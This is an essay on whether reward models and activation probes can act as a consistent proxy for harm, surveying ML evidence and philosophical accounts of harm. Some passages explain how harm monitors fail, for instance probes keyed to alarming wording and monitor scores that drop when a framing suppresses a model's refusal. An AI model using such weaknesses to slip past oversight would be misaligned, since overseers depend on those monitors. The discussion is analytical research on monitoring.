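# Whether one learned proxy can encode harm consistently across all training contexts

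## What would it mean for one proxy to encode harm in every context?

Developers want their AI systems not to harm anyone, but no instrument measures harm. Instead, they collect examples, ask people to judge them, and fit a network or a simple classifier to the judgements. The resulting score is a learned proxy, meaning a signal fitted to data and used in place of something nobody measures directly. It stands in for harm either while the system is in training or while the public is using it.

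What makes something harmful differs greatly from one context to the next. A context is a kind of situation in which people train or use a system, such as medical advice or file management. An overdose is harmful because of the size of the dose and the state of the patient's liver. Losing a pension is harmful because of the sum lost and how few working years remain to earn it back. Deleting an archive is harmful because nobody kept a copy. These facts are the grounds of each harm, and they have no obvious feature in common. Yet a general-purpose assistant may give medical advice, move money and edit files for the same person, and its developers would like one score that covers all these harms.

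### Reward models and probes

A reward model is a network that gives a piece of behaviour, usually a written answer, a single number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A language model with a small extra layer, which turns its last internal state into a number, scores both answers, and training adjusts the network until the answer people chose tends to score higher. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

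P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. The predicted chance is 50% if they are equal and about 88% if r₁ is 2 higher than r₂. Developers then use the fitted model to pick the highest-scoring of several candidate answers, or use its score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error towards whatever behaviour scores well.

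The formula uses only the gap between two scores, and both answers in a comparison belong to the same request. So one could add 5 to every score in medical conversations and nothing to the scores in file management, and the model would fit its training comparisons equally well. A network may settle on comparable scales across contexts anyway, but the comparisons don't force it to. *Safe RLHF* (2023) partly fixes this with a separate "cost model" for harm, fitted both to people's comparisons of how harmless two answers are and to a label marking each answer safe or unsafe. The labels give the scores a dividing point, and the fitted costs fall into two clusters on either side of it.

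Researchers have since applied reward models for harm to software that acts as well as talks. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) trains a reward model on human judgements of plans for repairing damage done by an agent operating a computer, then selects the plan that scores highest.

All of these models learn from people's preferences or judgments, which reflect harm only indirectly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, refers to a "learned proxy of human preference", not of harm. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, gives an extreme case in which someone ranks possible worlds from a handful of pictures. If one world has a genocide in a corner that the pictures don't show, it ranks about level with a world without one. The person cares a great deal about the difference but cannot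 see it, so the ranking doesn't reflect it.

A probe is a simple classifier fitted to a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes from a text at each layer. In the models that Tsatsos (2026) examined in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, each list contains between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. To build a probe for harm, researchers give the model prompts labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations at one layer, and find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones.

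Geometrically, the probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The probe's score depends only on how far along that direction an input's activations lie, so moving them at right angles to it leaves the score unchanged. An even simpler way to get such a direction is to average the activations over the harmful prompts and subtract the average over the harmless ones. Tsatsos calls the result the safety direction, but "harmfulness direction" is more descriptive because harmful and harmless inputs separate along it.

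Developers use a probe by setting a threshold and intervening when a score exceeds it. Probes add very little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs on the public versions of Gemini, its language model.

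These probes score requests, before any harm has occurred. The labels in XSTest, the prompt collection Tsatsos trained on, record whether a well-adjusted model should refuse. Harmful requests and harmful outcomes are related, but a probe that separates the requests perfectly could still be of little use when an assistant deletes the wrong folder while carrying out an innocent instruction.

### Three proxies for one assistant

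Suppose an assistant advises on doses, moves money and edits files. The table compares three candidate proxies across six invented cases. The baseline is the state we compare an outcome with to decide whether it harmed someone. Here, it is how the person would have fared if the assistant had done nothing.

| Context | What the assistant does | Grounds of harm | "The person complains" | "The quantity is large" | "The person ends up worse off than at the baseline" |
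|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | Advises ten times the safe dose of a painkiller | More than the patient's liver can clear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doses | Advises the usual dose | None | No | No | No |
| Money | Sends a whole pension fund to the wrong account | Savings gone, few working years left | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Money | Pays a small electricity bill | None | No | No | No |
| Files | Deletes one tiny file, the key to an encrypted family archive; the owner has not noticed | No other copy of the key exists | No | No | Yes |
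| Files | Deletes 80,000 duplicate files | None: the originals remain | No | Yes | No |

*Illustration only: the cases are invented.*

On doses and money, the three proxies agree with one another and with the truth, so a developer who had only those four cases would have no reason to prefer any of them. On the file cases, the complaint proxy misses the lost key, and the quantity proxy gets both cases backwards. Only the comparison with the baseline is right in every case, but these cases are easy to judge intuitively, which hides how much the answer depends on the choice of baseline, a choice philosophers dispute. The comparison is also the hardest of the three proxies to compute, because it requires estimating how well off someone would otherwise have been, whereas complaints and quantities leave records.

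The complaint proxy resembles an example in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, in which one network predicts what will happen to a diamond on a pedestal and a second, the reporter, answers questions about the prediction. One possible reporter gives the answer that a person watching the predicted video would give, and another gives the answer that fits what actually happened. As long as the video matches reality, both answer that the diamond is still there, so such footage can't distinguish them. They disagree when the diamond is gone but the video still shows it. The archive's owner is in much the same position before trying to open the archive.

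### What "consistent" could mean

Calling a proxy consistent may mean only that it gives right answers on the cases used to fit it. A stronger claim is that it also gives right answers in new contexts. The strongest claim is that it does so because it responds to the harm relation in every context. This relation holds between an act and a person when the act harms that person, whatever makes the act harmful.

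Success in training is poor evidence of success elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing because it had learned their positions. It could also have solved the training task by using shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The researchers report the same failure in a pneumonia classifier, which did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to recognise particular hospitals, for instance by a metal token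 on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was in each.

Chance can decide which rule a network learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) started with five versions of a language model that differed only in the random numbers used in their initial training, then trained 20 new models from each, using different random numbers every time. The resulting models varied substantially in how much they relied on particular shortcuts. Two teams could likewise train a harm proxy the same way and get equally good training results, but one could end up with the analogue of "complains" and the other with the analogue of "large".

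What went wrong with the stars and the X-rays is called distribution shift, a change between the situations a system was trained on and those it is used in later. The shift can happen without a change of subject. The probes of Kramár and colleagues failed to carry over from short prompts to long ones, although both were about cyberattacks. Many shifts do no damage, because the damage depends on how often the proxy and its target disagree. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses that frequency to define the dangerous kind of shift, in which cases where the intended goal and the proxy favour different actions are very rare in training but common in deployment. If a proxy errs on exactly those cases, and they make up 1% of training and 60% of later use, its accuracy falls from 99% to 40% even though the proxy hasn't changed.

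A proxy that passes in a new context may still be tracking the wrong thing. If the quantity proxy were given a fourth job, ordering stock for a small shop where the orders that hurt the owner happen to be the very large ones, it would do well. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, even though rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint. The experimenters would have kept finding evidence of colour vision in new mazes, as long as they used the same paint.

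A network that has learned many separate rules could also pass a test on new contexts. From a very broad training set, it might have learned one limit for doses, another for transfers, a list of file types to leave alone, and a few hundred more such rules. Most new contexts would be close enough to one of these rules for the network to answer correctly, even though nothing in it would correspond to harm as such.

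*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) treats a harm score read from a language model's activations as a mixture of a judgement about the request and the model's plan to refuse it. Well-trained models refuse most harmful requests, so a score that reflected only the plan would look accurate on ordinary prompts, including new ones. But if a clever framing stopped the model from refusing, the plan would disappear and the score would fall, just when a monitor would be most useful.

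To encode harm in every context, a proxy must respond to the same relation in each one, even if it has given the right answers so far. "Every context" includes contexts nobody has tested, and past successes are evidence about those only to the extent that whatever produced the successes is still present. The facts needed to detect the relation can vary. Finding that someone is worse off takes physiology in one case and a check of the backups in another. A proxy that tracks the harm relation will still make mistakes when its information is wrong, for example when it includes a second copy of the key that doesn't exist. Better information corrects those mistakes, but more information about the key will not help a proxy that only measures file size.

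### Scoring a proxy with AUROC

Research on harm proxies mostly reports AUROC, or AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide for clinical laboratories, credits a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil with linking AUROC to a standard rank-based statistical test.

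For example, if two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.5 and two harmless cases score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful case scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

In the invented assistant example, all three proxies have an AUROC of 1 on doses and on money. On files, the baseline comparison still has an AUROC of 1, but the quantity proxy has 0. The complaint proxy has 0.5 because it scores both file cases the same, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking.

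AUROC measures how well a proxy ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, regardless of threshold, so it can hide inconsistency between contexts. Suppose that, of the four scores in the numerical example, 0.9 and 0.7 belong to a harmful and a harmless dose, and 0.5 and 0.2 to a harmful and a harmless deletion. A paper that reported one AUROC per context would show two perfect scores. But the proxy has no common scale across the two contexts, so any single threshold low enough to catch the harmful deletion also flags the harmless dose.

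A good AUROC also doesn't show what the proxy is detecting. XSTest includes safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" (a process is a running program). On that set, the probes in Tsatsos's study beat a classifier that used only the words of the prompt by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On prompts from other collections, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of one group of benign prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Without the word-only classifier for comparison, the AUROC would not have shown how much the probes' performance depended on wording.

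### Three questions that people run together

Whether one proxy can encode harm in every context depends on whether there is a single harm relation to encode, whether a signal fitted to examples could learn it, and whether present systems have learned it. Most combinations of answers are possible. There might be a single relation that ordinary training data is never enough to identify, for the same reason that the four dose and money cases weren't. Or a signal might be able to learn the relation from the right cases, but present systems might have learned to respond to alarming words instead.

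Evidence on one of these questions is often used to answer another. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that many of the things researchers classify under safety, including deception and damage to life, have meaning only once someone specifies the context, and that many harms exist only in relation to competing values. This is a serious reason to doubt that "harm" names one thing, though the conclusion does not follow directly. "Too big to fit" also means nothing until we know what has to go into what, yet it is the same relation for a sofa and a doorway as for a foot and a shoe. We would expect the grounds for calling something harmful to depend on context whether or not harm is a single relation, so the argument has to rest on the conflicts of value.

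Conversely, a probe can work across contexts even if the network has not found what harms have in common. Suppose a probe separates harmful from harmless prompts about medicine, money and files, all with an AUROC near 1. A patchwork of local rules would produce the same numbers even if harms had nothing in common.

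## What do different harms have in common?

A proxy can respond to one harm relation in every context only if there is such a relation. Harms can vary widely and still share a single relation. Poisoning someone, pushing them out of an aeroplane and locking them up without water are very different acts, yet each can be murder, because each can be a way of killing someone intentionally and wrongly. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, use this comparison to argue that harm, too, is one thing that comes about in many ways. Other philosophers think that the word covers more than one relation, that whether something counts as harm depends on the comparison speakers have in mind, or that the concept is so muddled that ethics should do without it.

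Philosophers argue about what harm is mostly through cases. One proposes a definition, and another describes a situation that it wrongly counts as harm or wrongly leaves out. Two distinctions help in following these arguments. Suppose Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, separates whether Bob is in a harmed state from whether Ann harmed him. An act can also harm someone in one respect, which philosophers call *pro tanto* harm, without harming them overall. Surgery that saves a patient's life harms her by cutting her open, but on balance it benefits her.

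### Five accounts, five cases

The most popular definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for someone if and only if they are better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur than they are as a result of it. The closest possible world is the imagined situation without the event that otherwise differs as little as possible from the real one.

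On the temporal account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they were before. This avoids speculation about what might have happened otherwise. On the causal account, an act harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state. Supporters disagree about what makes a state bad, and the version in the table counts a state as bad if the person is worse off in it than before.

Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, discusses two non-comparative accounts of harm. For Seana Shiffrin, a harm is a condition that clashes severely with the person's will. Rabenberg objects that mice can suffer harm although they probably have no wills. Elizabeth Harman's view is roughly that people suffer harm when they are in a bad state of any kind, and the table uses that version.

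On Unruh's hybrid account, someone suffers harm if and only if either their welfare is below a neutral level (ill-being) or their well-being is lower than it was before.

| Case | Usual verdict | Counterfactual | Temporal | Causal | Non-comparative | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loan shark breaks a shopkeeper's legs just before hired thugs would have done it | Harm | No harm | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
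| A man keeps golf clubs he was going to give to a friend | Disputed | Harm | No harm | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| A treatment slows a dying patient's decline | No harm by the doctor | No harm | Harm | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| A drug takes a few IQ points from a brilliant professor | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| A mother drugs a sick child so that he never recovers | Harm | Harm | No harm | No harm | Harm | Harm |

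*The non-comparative and hybrid columns concern only whether the person is in a harmed state, whoever or whatever is responsible.*

The temporal account implies that a doctor harms a patient whose disease gets worse during treatment. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, points out that medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, instead of comparing patients before and after treatment. Adding a requirement that the act cause the decline clears the doctor, since the treatment doesn't cause it. But the requirement doesn't help with the child, whom the drug kept from recovering but left no worse off than before. Nor does it help when you push someone out of the path of a car and they skin a knee, because you have caused them to be worse off than they were a moment ago, even though you saved their life.

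The professor is a problem for non-comparative accounts because she is still very clever and so isn't in a bad state. Shiffrin accepts this sort of result, holding that a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars suffers no harm. Unruh replies that people who lose welfare generally have a claim to compensation, whereas people who merely miss out on a benefit don't, and that harm is the natural explanation of the difference. Rabenberg challenges Harman's account of harming with the case of a not very skilled magician who replaces someone's missing arm with one that hurts when raised. The magician has caused a bad state, but it would be odd to call the gift a harm.

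The hybrid column does best. Its one apparent mistake, on the dying patient, disappears once we separate harm from harming, because the patient does suffer harm and the disease causes it. But Unruh gets this result by leaving open when an act counts as harming someone, which is what a developer would want to know about an assistant's actions.

### Damage that would have happened anyway

Philosophers call the loan shark's case pre-emption, because one cause acts before another that would have done the same damage. The shopkeeper's legs would have been broken either way, so on the counterfactual account the loan shark didn't harm him.

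Hanna defends the account using an example from Ben Bradley, its best-known critic. Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Hanna accepts that the heart attack doesn't harm him overall if it is no more painful than the cannonball would have been. But Hanna argues that it harms him pro tanto, because it hurts and because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive him of the rest of his life. Hanna uses this to try to explain why the heart attack seems harmful even though Batman, had he known he was about to die anyway, would have had little reason to care which killed him.

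de Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, finds this unconvincing. In surgery, the incision is necessary to prevent something worse, while the heart attack merely happened to come first. Hanna's reply also makes the overall verdict depend on which death is more painful, when what seems to harm Batman is dying. Hanna's group of events does take the death into account, but only as a pro tanto harm, so anyone who thinks that the heart attack was bad for Batman all things considered will still object.

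A harder case, due to Alastair Norcross, involves only one attacker. Bobby Knight, a basketball coach known for his temper, chokes a philosopher. Because of his anger-management classes, he stops there; otherwise he would have dismembered the man. On the counterfactual account, the choking was a benefit. Hanna agrees that this is unacceptable if Knight acted freely, and so proposes comparing free acts with the closest world in which the agent doesn't freely do anything of that type. The agent's more fundamental intentions determine the type. Knight intended to hurt the philosopher, so the right comparison is with a world in which he leaves him alone.

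This gives the right answer in Knight, but it makes whether someone suffered harm depend on what another person was thinking. It also doesn't help with the shopkeeper's case, because the thugs would still have come if the loan shark had left him alone, and Hanna accepts that there is no overall harm in cases with a second attacker.

Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, doubts that these cases can refute anything. He compares the loan shark with a hotel guest who hands back an unused drink coupon, which the receptionist passes to a new arrival. The drink makes the new arrival ill, but the receptionist had plenty of other coupons to give him. Here, too, one cause pre-empts another, yet people typically say that the first guest did no harm. Northcott concludes that framing strongly influences our verdicts on pre-emption. But the loan shark attacks his victim deliberately, while the guest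 has no idea what will happen, so people may be responding to a real difference between the cases. Even so, a definition shouldn't be accepted or rejected because of the loan shark case alone.

Unruh attributes part of the puzzle to confusing whether something is a harm with how far someone is responsible for it. A broken nose is a harm whether or not it was avoidable, but the attacker's responsibility for it depends partly on what would have happened otherwise.

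### Benefits that someone withholds

In the full version of the golf clubs case, Batman buys the clubs for Robin, but the Joker talks Batman into keeping them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the counterfactual account, Batman harmed Robin by changing his mind. Bradley objects that merely failing to benefit someone isn't harming them.

Hanna has three replies. First, often nothing happens when someone fails to give a present, and an account of harmful events needn't apply to non-events. Second, if Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one in which he never makes up his mind, in which case Robin still wouldn't have got the car. Third, Hanna thinks Batman does harm Robin in the golf clubs case, though only slightly. After all, the Joker harms Robin by depriving him of the clubs, and he does it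 through Batman's change of mind, which has the same effect on Robin.

De Villiers-Botha answers each of these. Treating omissions as non-events favours people who never think of others. If it never occurs to Batman to save a drowning Robin, he doesn't count as harming him, while a kinder man who considered giving Robin a hundred dollars and decided against it might. Hanna also offers no principled way to decide which world is closest. The Joker is incidental, because if Batman simply changes his mind, the account still implies harm and Hanna's argument from the Joker no longer applies.

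This last objection seems right, but it doesn't refute the account, because Hanna can accept that Batman causes a very small harm or set a minimum size for harms. A minimum size wouldn't satisfy de Villiers-Botha, who thinks our verdicts on withheld benefits depend on what the benefit means for the person's well-being. A well-off person who refuses a starving person a life-saving meal may well harm them. The counterfactual account is supposed to work with any theory of well-being, but de Villiers-Botha argues that it isn't actually neutral between them.

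In Northcott's example, you ask a friend to water your plants while you are away, the friend forgets, and the plants die. They would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, but almost nobody thinks she harmed you. The outcome and the form of the counterfactual are the same in both cases, so neither explains why only the friend did harm. Northcott argues that we compare the friend's behaviour with what we expected of the friend, and we expected nothing of the Queen.

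### The same act against different baselines

The same act can count as a harm or a benefit depending on the baseline it is compared with. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) discusses an example in which Norcross's father writes a will that leaves Norcross half of the estate. Norcross has been a bad son and deserves nothing, but without a will he would have inherited everything. Suppose the estate is worth £200,000, so he receives £100,000. The will harmed him if the baseline is no will, since he receives £100,000 less, but it benefited him if the baseline is a will that disinherited him, since he receives £100,000 more.

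Norcross thinks both descriptions can be true. On his contextualist account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been under the "appropriate alternative", and which alternative is appropriate depends on the conversation. The father harmed his son if the speakers are discussing how the son planned to invest the whole estate, but benefited him if they are discussing how he behaved as a son. The only underlying facts are that the will left the son worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another.

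Northcott puts the comparison into the definition. Let c be what happened and e its effect, and let c\* and e\* be the alternatives that matter in the context. Someone suffers harm just in case both of these hold:

1. c rather than c\* causes e rather than e\*.
2. e leaves the person worse off than e\* would have.

There is no fact about whether an act was harmful until someone specifies the alternative. Sipping hemlock harmed Socrates compared with sipping wine, but not compared with guzzling hemlock. Once the alternative is specified, a claim about harm is as objective as any other claim about what would have happened.

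Eggleston defends the standard view that some acts simply harm people. If Norcross were right that this depends on the conversation, someone could truthfully say, "Yesterday I called the act a harming, and what I said was true, but the act was not a harming." People know that "here" refers to different places in different conversations, but they don't treat "harm" that way. Johansson and Risberg make a similar point with "tall". Someone can count as tall among colleagues but not among basketball players, whereas a mosquito bite is still harmful in a conversation about deaths.

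These are good arguments about how people use the word, though people could be unaware of a comparison they are making. Eggleston still has to say what an act should be compared with. He rejects the closest possible world as the baseline because of Knight, and notes that it generally makes bad people look better, because the more malevolent someone is, the more likely their alternative to a cruel act was a crueller one. He thinks we should instead ask how the person affected would have fared if the agent had been inactive or absent.

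Eggleston tests this on another of Norcross's cases. A victim is about to suffer excruciating pain, and you can press any of a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. Button 99 reduces the pain slightly, each lower number reduces it further, and button 0 prevents it entirely. You press 99. Norcross is sure that this harms the victim, because you could have pressed 0. Eggleston replies that pressing 99 is a monstrous choice but also a tiny benefit to the victim. He then reverses the case. Vincent is about to enjoy extreme pleasure, every button takes some of it away, and Angela presses the one that takes away least. On Norcross's reasoning she has benefited Vincent, which seems wrong, since she has only reduced his pleasure. Eggleston admits that the dispute is largely a clash of intuitions.

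Immerman reaches a similar baseline from three requirements. The baseline should hold outside factors such as the disease constant. It should replace the act with something neutral, which rules out comparing a choking with a dismemberment. It should also keep harm separate from duty. A parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler does what duty requires and still harms the dog, so "what the agent ought to have done" is the wrong comparison. This leaves Immerman with the "worse than nothing" account, on which an act harms someone if they would have fared better had the agent done nothing to them.

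This account handles the doctor, Knight and the dog well, but it handles neglect much less well. An owner who lets a pet starve has done nothing to it, and Immerman accepts that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm. The forgetful friend presumably didn't harm the owner of the plants either. On this account, the loan shark also does no harm, since the thugs would have arrived if he had done nothing.

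### Bradley's case for dropping the concept

Bradley argued in 2012 that a good account of harm should fit our judgements about cases and explain what all harms have in common, and that the existing accounts fail. He called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and concluded that it should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. He also suspected that we are more likely to call an act harmful when we think it wrong, which would help to explain why no simple definition fits our judgements. He didn't deny that we have reasons to avoid harming people, but he thought that moral principles should be stated in other terms.

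Johansson and Risberg reply that repeated failures to define a concept don't show that it is a jumble. Bradley thinks the counterfactual account implies too much harm in the golf clubs case, and adding further conditions joined by "or" could only make it imply more. If moral disapproval distorts our judgements about harm, anyone defining harm can discount some of the judgements that don't fit their definition. Hanna relies on this when he suggests that we excuse Batman and blame the Joker partly because the Joker means ill.

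They also offer their own definition: an event harms someone if and only if it adversely affects that person's well-being. They don't define "adversely affects", but they think we understand it well enough from its other uses. A stock market crash can adversely affect the economy even if another crash would otherwise have done equal damage, and by the same reasoning the loan shark harms the shopkeeper. When it is unclear whether someone was harmed, as with the golf clubs, it is equally unclear whether their well-being was adversely affected.

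This is a fair answer to Bradley, but it keeps harm unified by leaving the difficult part undefined. Johansson and Risberg accept that their account is in some sense less informative than its rivals, and they suspect that no single kind of fact makes an effect adverse. Sometimes it may be what the event caused, and sometimes what would have happened without it. Unruh uses much the same idea to explain why the hybrid account describes one thing despite its "or", saying that in both halves something adversely affects the person's welfare. That fits the professor, who has lost something, better than it fits someone who has been in pain since birth.

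### What a proxy would have to track

Nearly all of these accounts require some measure of how well off a person is. Northcott points out that money is a bad measure, because the same loss does more damage to a poor person than to a rich one. The period over which well-being is measured also matters. He discusses the hero of *The Six Million Dollar Man*, who loses his legs in an accident and receives better bionic ones. The accident would count as a harm under a proxy that measured his well-being that week, but as a benefit under one that measured it over his lifetime.

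The temporal account would require a proxy to apply that measure before and after the act. The causal account would also require it to estimate how much of the change the act caused. An account like Harman's would require only one measurement and a threshold, while Shiffrin's would require the proxy to track the person's will. Each account gives the proxy a single target but leads to the errors in the table.

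The counterfactual account also gives a single target, the gap between how the person fares and how they would have fared, but only once the comparison is fixed. Using the closest possible world as the comparison would be dangerous in training. Johansson and Risberg describe a case of Erik Carlson's that shows why. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a system has four options, which would leave a user's welfare at 100, 90, 10 or 0. If it didn't take the option worth 90, it would take the one worth 100, and if it didn't take the option worth 10, it would take the one worth 0. By this standard, the option worth 90 harms the user and the option worth 10 benefits them, so a penalty for harm would favour the option worth 10 over the one worth 90. Comparing every option with doing nothing solves this problem, because all four then share a baseline. But a proxy built that way would measure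 no harm when an assistant failed to send a reminder about a vital medicine.

The hybrid account provides a single yes-or-no target but no single amount of harm. Unruh imagines Ann, whose welfare has fallen from 15 to 5, and Bob, whose welfare has always been −5. Subtracting the 5 that Ann still has from the 10 she lost gives a net harm of 5, the same as Bob's. This is absurd, because Ann is doing well and Bob is doing badly. Unruh concludes that we should keep losses and low levels of welfare separate. A reward model that outputs one number would have to combine them, and the hybrid account has no rule for that.

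If Norcross or Northcott is right, the act and its outcome don't determine whether there was harm. A proxy given only those two facts about the father's will would get the label "harm" from one judge and "benefit" from another, and more data wouldn't resolve the conflict. Its target could be consistent if it also received the baseline as an input, or if its developers chose one baseline for every case.

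On Johansson and Risberg's account, harm is the same concept in every training context, but no formula defines it. Developers who accepted this account couldn't calculate harm from welfare levels and a baseline, so they would have to teach the concept through examples.

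## Can a concept be learned when no shared feature marks its cases?

If no formula defines harm, developers have to teach it with examples. That looks hopeless if the examples have nothing in common apart from being harmful, and many philosophers think evaluative words in general, such as "cruel", "kind" and "wrong", cover cases with no other shared feature. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes Margaret Little's example that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap, in which a doctor draws fluid through a needle in the back, is not. Little thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts share without using the idea of cruelty.

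Philosophers call this lack of a shared feature shapelessness. Väyrynen defines an evaluative word as shapeless if the things it correctly applies to share no real similarity, or at least none describable in non-evaluative terms. If "harmful" is shapeless, no description in terms of doses, sums of money, backups and the like picks out all the harms and nothing else.

Shapelessness, in Väyrynen's sense, is a claim about more than what people have in mind when they use a word like "cruel". Someone can understand "water" without knowing any chemistry, yet chemists found something that all water shares. If cruelty is shapeless, no one can make a similar discovery about it. Väyrynen found no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and the strongest conclusion he had seen anyone openly defend was that, for all we know, it is true. John McDowell, who is usually credited with the idea,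 claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it.

### Features that change sides

Holism about reasons is the related idea that a single feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. Its best-known defender is Jonathan Dancy. Levine repeats some of his examples in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*. Returning something you borrowed is usually good, but not if you find out that the lender stole it. Telling the truth is usually good, but it would be regrettable to tell a Gestapo agent even the correct time.

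The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses a funny remark to show how context can change whether, and how strongly, a feature counts as a reason. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason at all to make it, rather than a reason that something else outweighs. An appreciative audience allows the humour to count as a reason, and an unduly sombre mood makes it a stronger one.

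Dancy is also a particularist, meaning he doesn't think moral judgement depends on having a stock of principles. Holism alone doesn't establish this, because a rule might determine how a feature counts in each case. Kant, on one reading in the encyclopedia, thought that the happiness an act brings counts in its favour whenever both the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with his supreme moral principle, and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". His opponents answer that whether they would be accidents depends on what goodness is, which holism doesn't settle.

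In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) argues that philosophers who think a word like "tactful" can't be split into a neutral description and a verdict must also accept shapelessness, and with it holism and particularism. Väyrynen doubts the step to particularism, because several kinds of act could have nothing in common and still each fall under a rough principle that acts of that kind are wrong if all else is equal. For a harm proxy, this would again mean a patchwork of local rules.

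### How people go on to new cases

The best-known argument against shapelessness comes from Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Their opening example is an act that breaks a promise, which we judge wrong. We change our minds when we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, then return to our original verdict when we learn that many more people died as a result. As Cullity (2018) points out, they are prepared to accept that a feature can count in favor of an act in one case and against it in another, but they reject the claim that there are no principles.

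Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their case in order to attack it. In outline, it goes like this:

1. People learn a moral word from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
3. The best explanation of this ability is that the cases share a pattern, which people have picked up.
4. Moral words apply because of how things are in non-moral respects, so the pattern must be there in the non-moral facts.
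5. Therefore, the cases are not shapeless.

The pattern can be loose. Wittgenstein thought that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Suppose there are just four games. Games 1 and 2 share feature A, games 2 and 3 share feature B, and games 3 and 4 share feature C. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would count having "A or B or C" as a pattern all four share. Tsu grants that this is more than the trivial pattern of being game 1, 2, 3 or 4. A learner can use "A or B or C" to classify a fifth game, but can't do that with a list of the first four.

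Tsu mainly argues against the idea that only a shared pattern could explain how we apply a concept to new cases, and he offers other explanations. Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people learn most concepts from typical examples, since they take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests that people learn rules of thumb with exceptions. For example, they infer that Tweety flies when they hear that Tweety is a bird, but drop that conclusion when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu adds, following Jay Garfield, that a pattern would have to be short and clear for people to learn it, and it would then be odd that nobody has managed to write it down.

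These are good objections to the idea that every case shares a feature, but the cases can still follow a pattern. "Close enough to a typical example" is a rule that a computer can apply once someone has defined how to measure closeness, and a computer can also apply defaults with a list of exceptions. Garfield's point seems weaker for machines than for people, since a network can use millions of adjustable numbers to fit a pattern that nobody could state in a sentence.

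McDowell instead explains that our response to the cases may be what unites them, and that a person acquires this response by sharing a way of life. Tsu gives the example of a grown man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his elderly parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety, but a foreigner might notice everything that several such performances have in common and still not understand why anyone would call them pious. On this view, the acts themselves may share a pattern, but they don't have to.

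Roberts, quoted by Väyrynen, concludes that an outsider couldn't learn to mimic how insiders use an evaluative word without engaging with their values. A harm proxy fitted to people's judgements closely resembles that outsider. If its outputs kept matching careful judges' verdicts in contexts far from its training data, that would be some evidence against her claim. But she could reply that a network trained on vast amounts of human writing has been extensively exposed to human values, and so isn't an outsider.

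Tsu also questions whether a word must track a non-moral pattern to apply consistently. People consistently use "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in chemistry and structure and sometimes in colour. All jade shares the property of being jadeite or nephrite, but Tsu dismisses this as the trivial kind of pattern. He adds that whether two things are similar depends on how one measures similarity, and that Jackson, Pettit and Smith never supply a measure.

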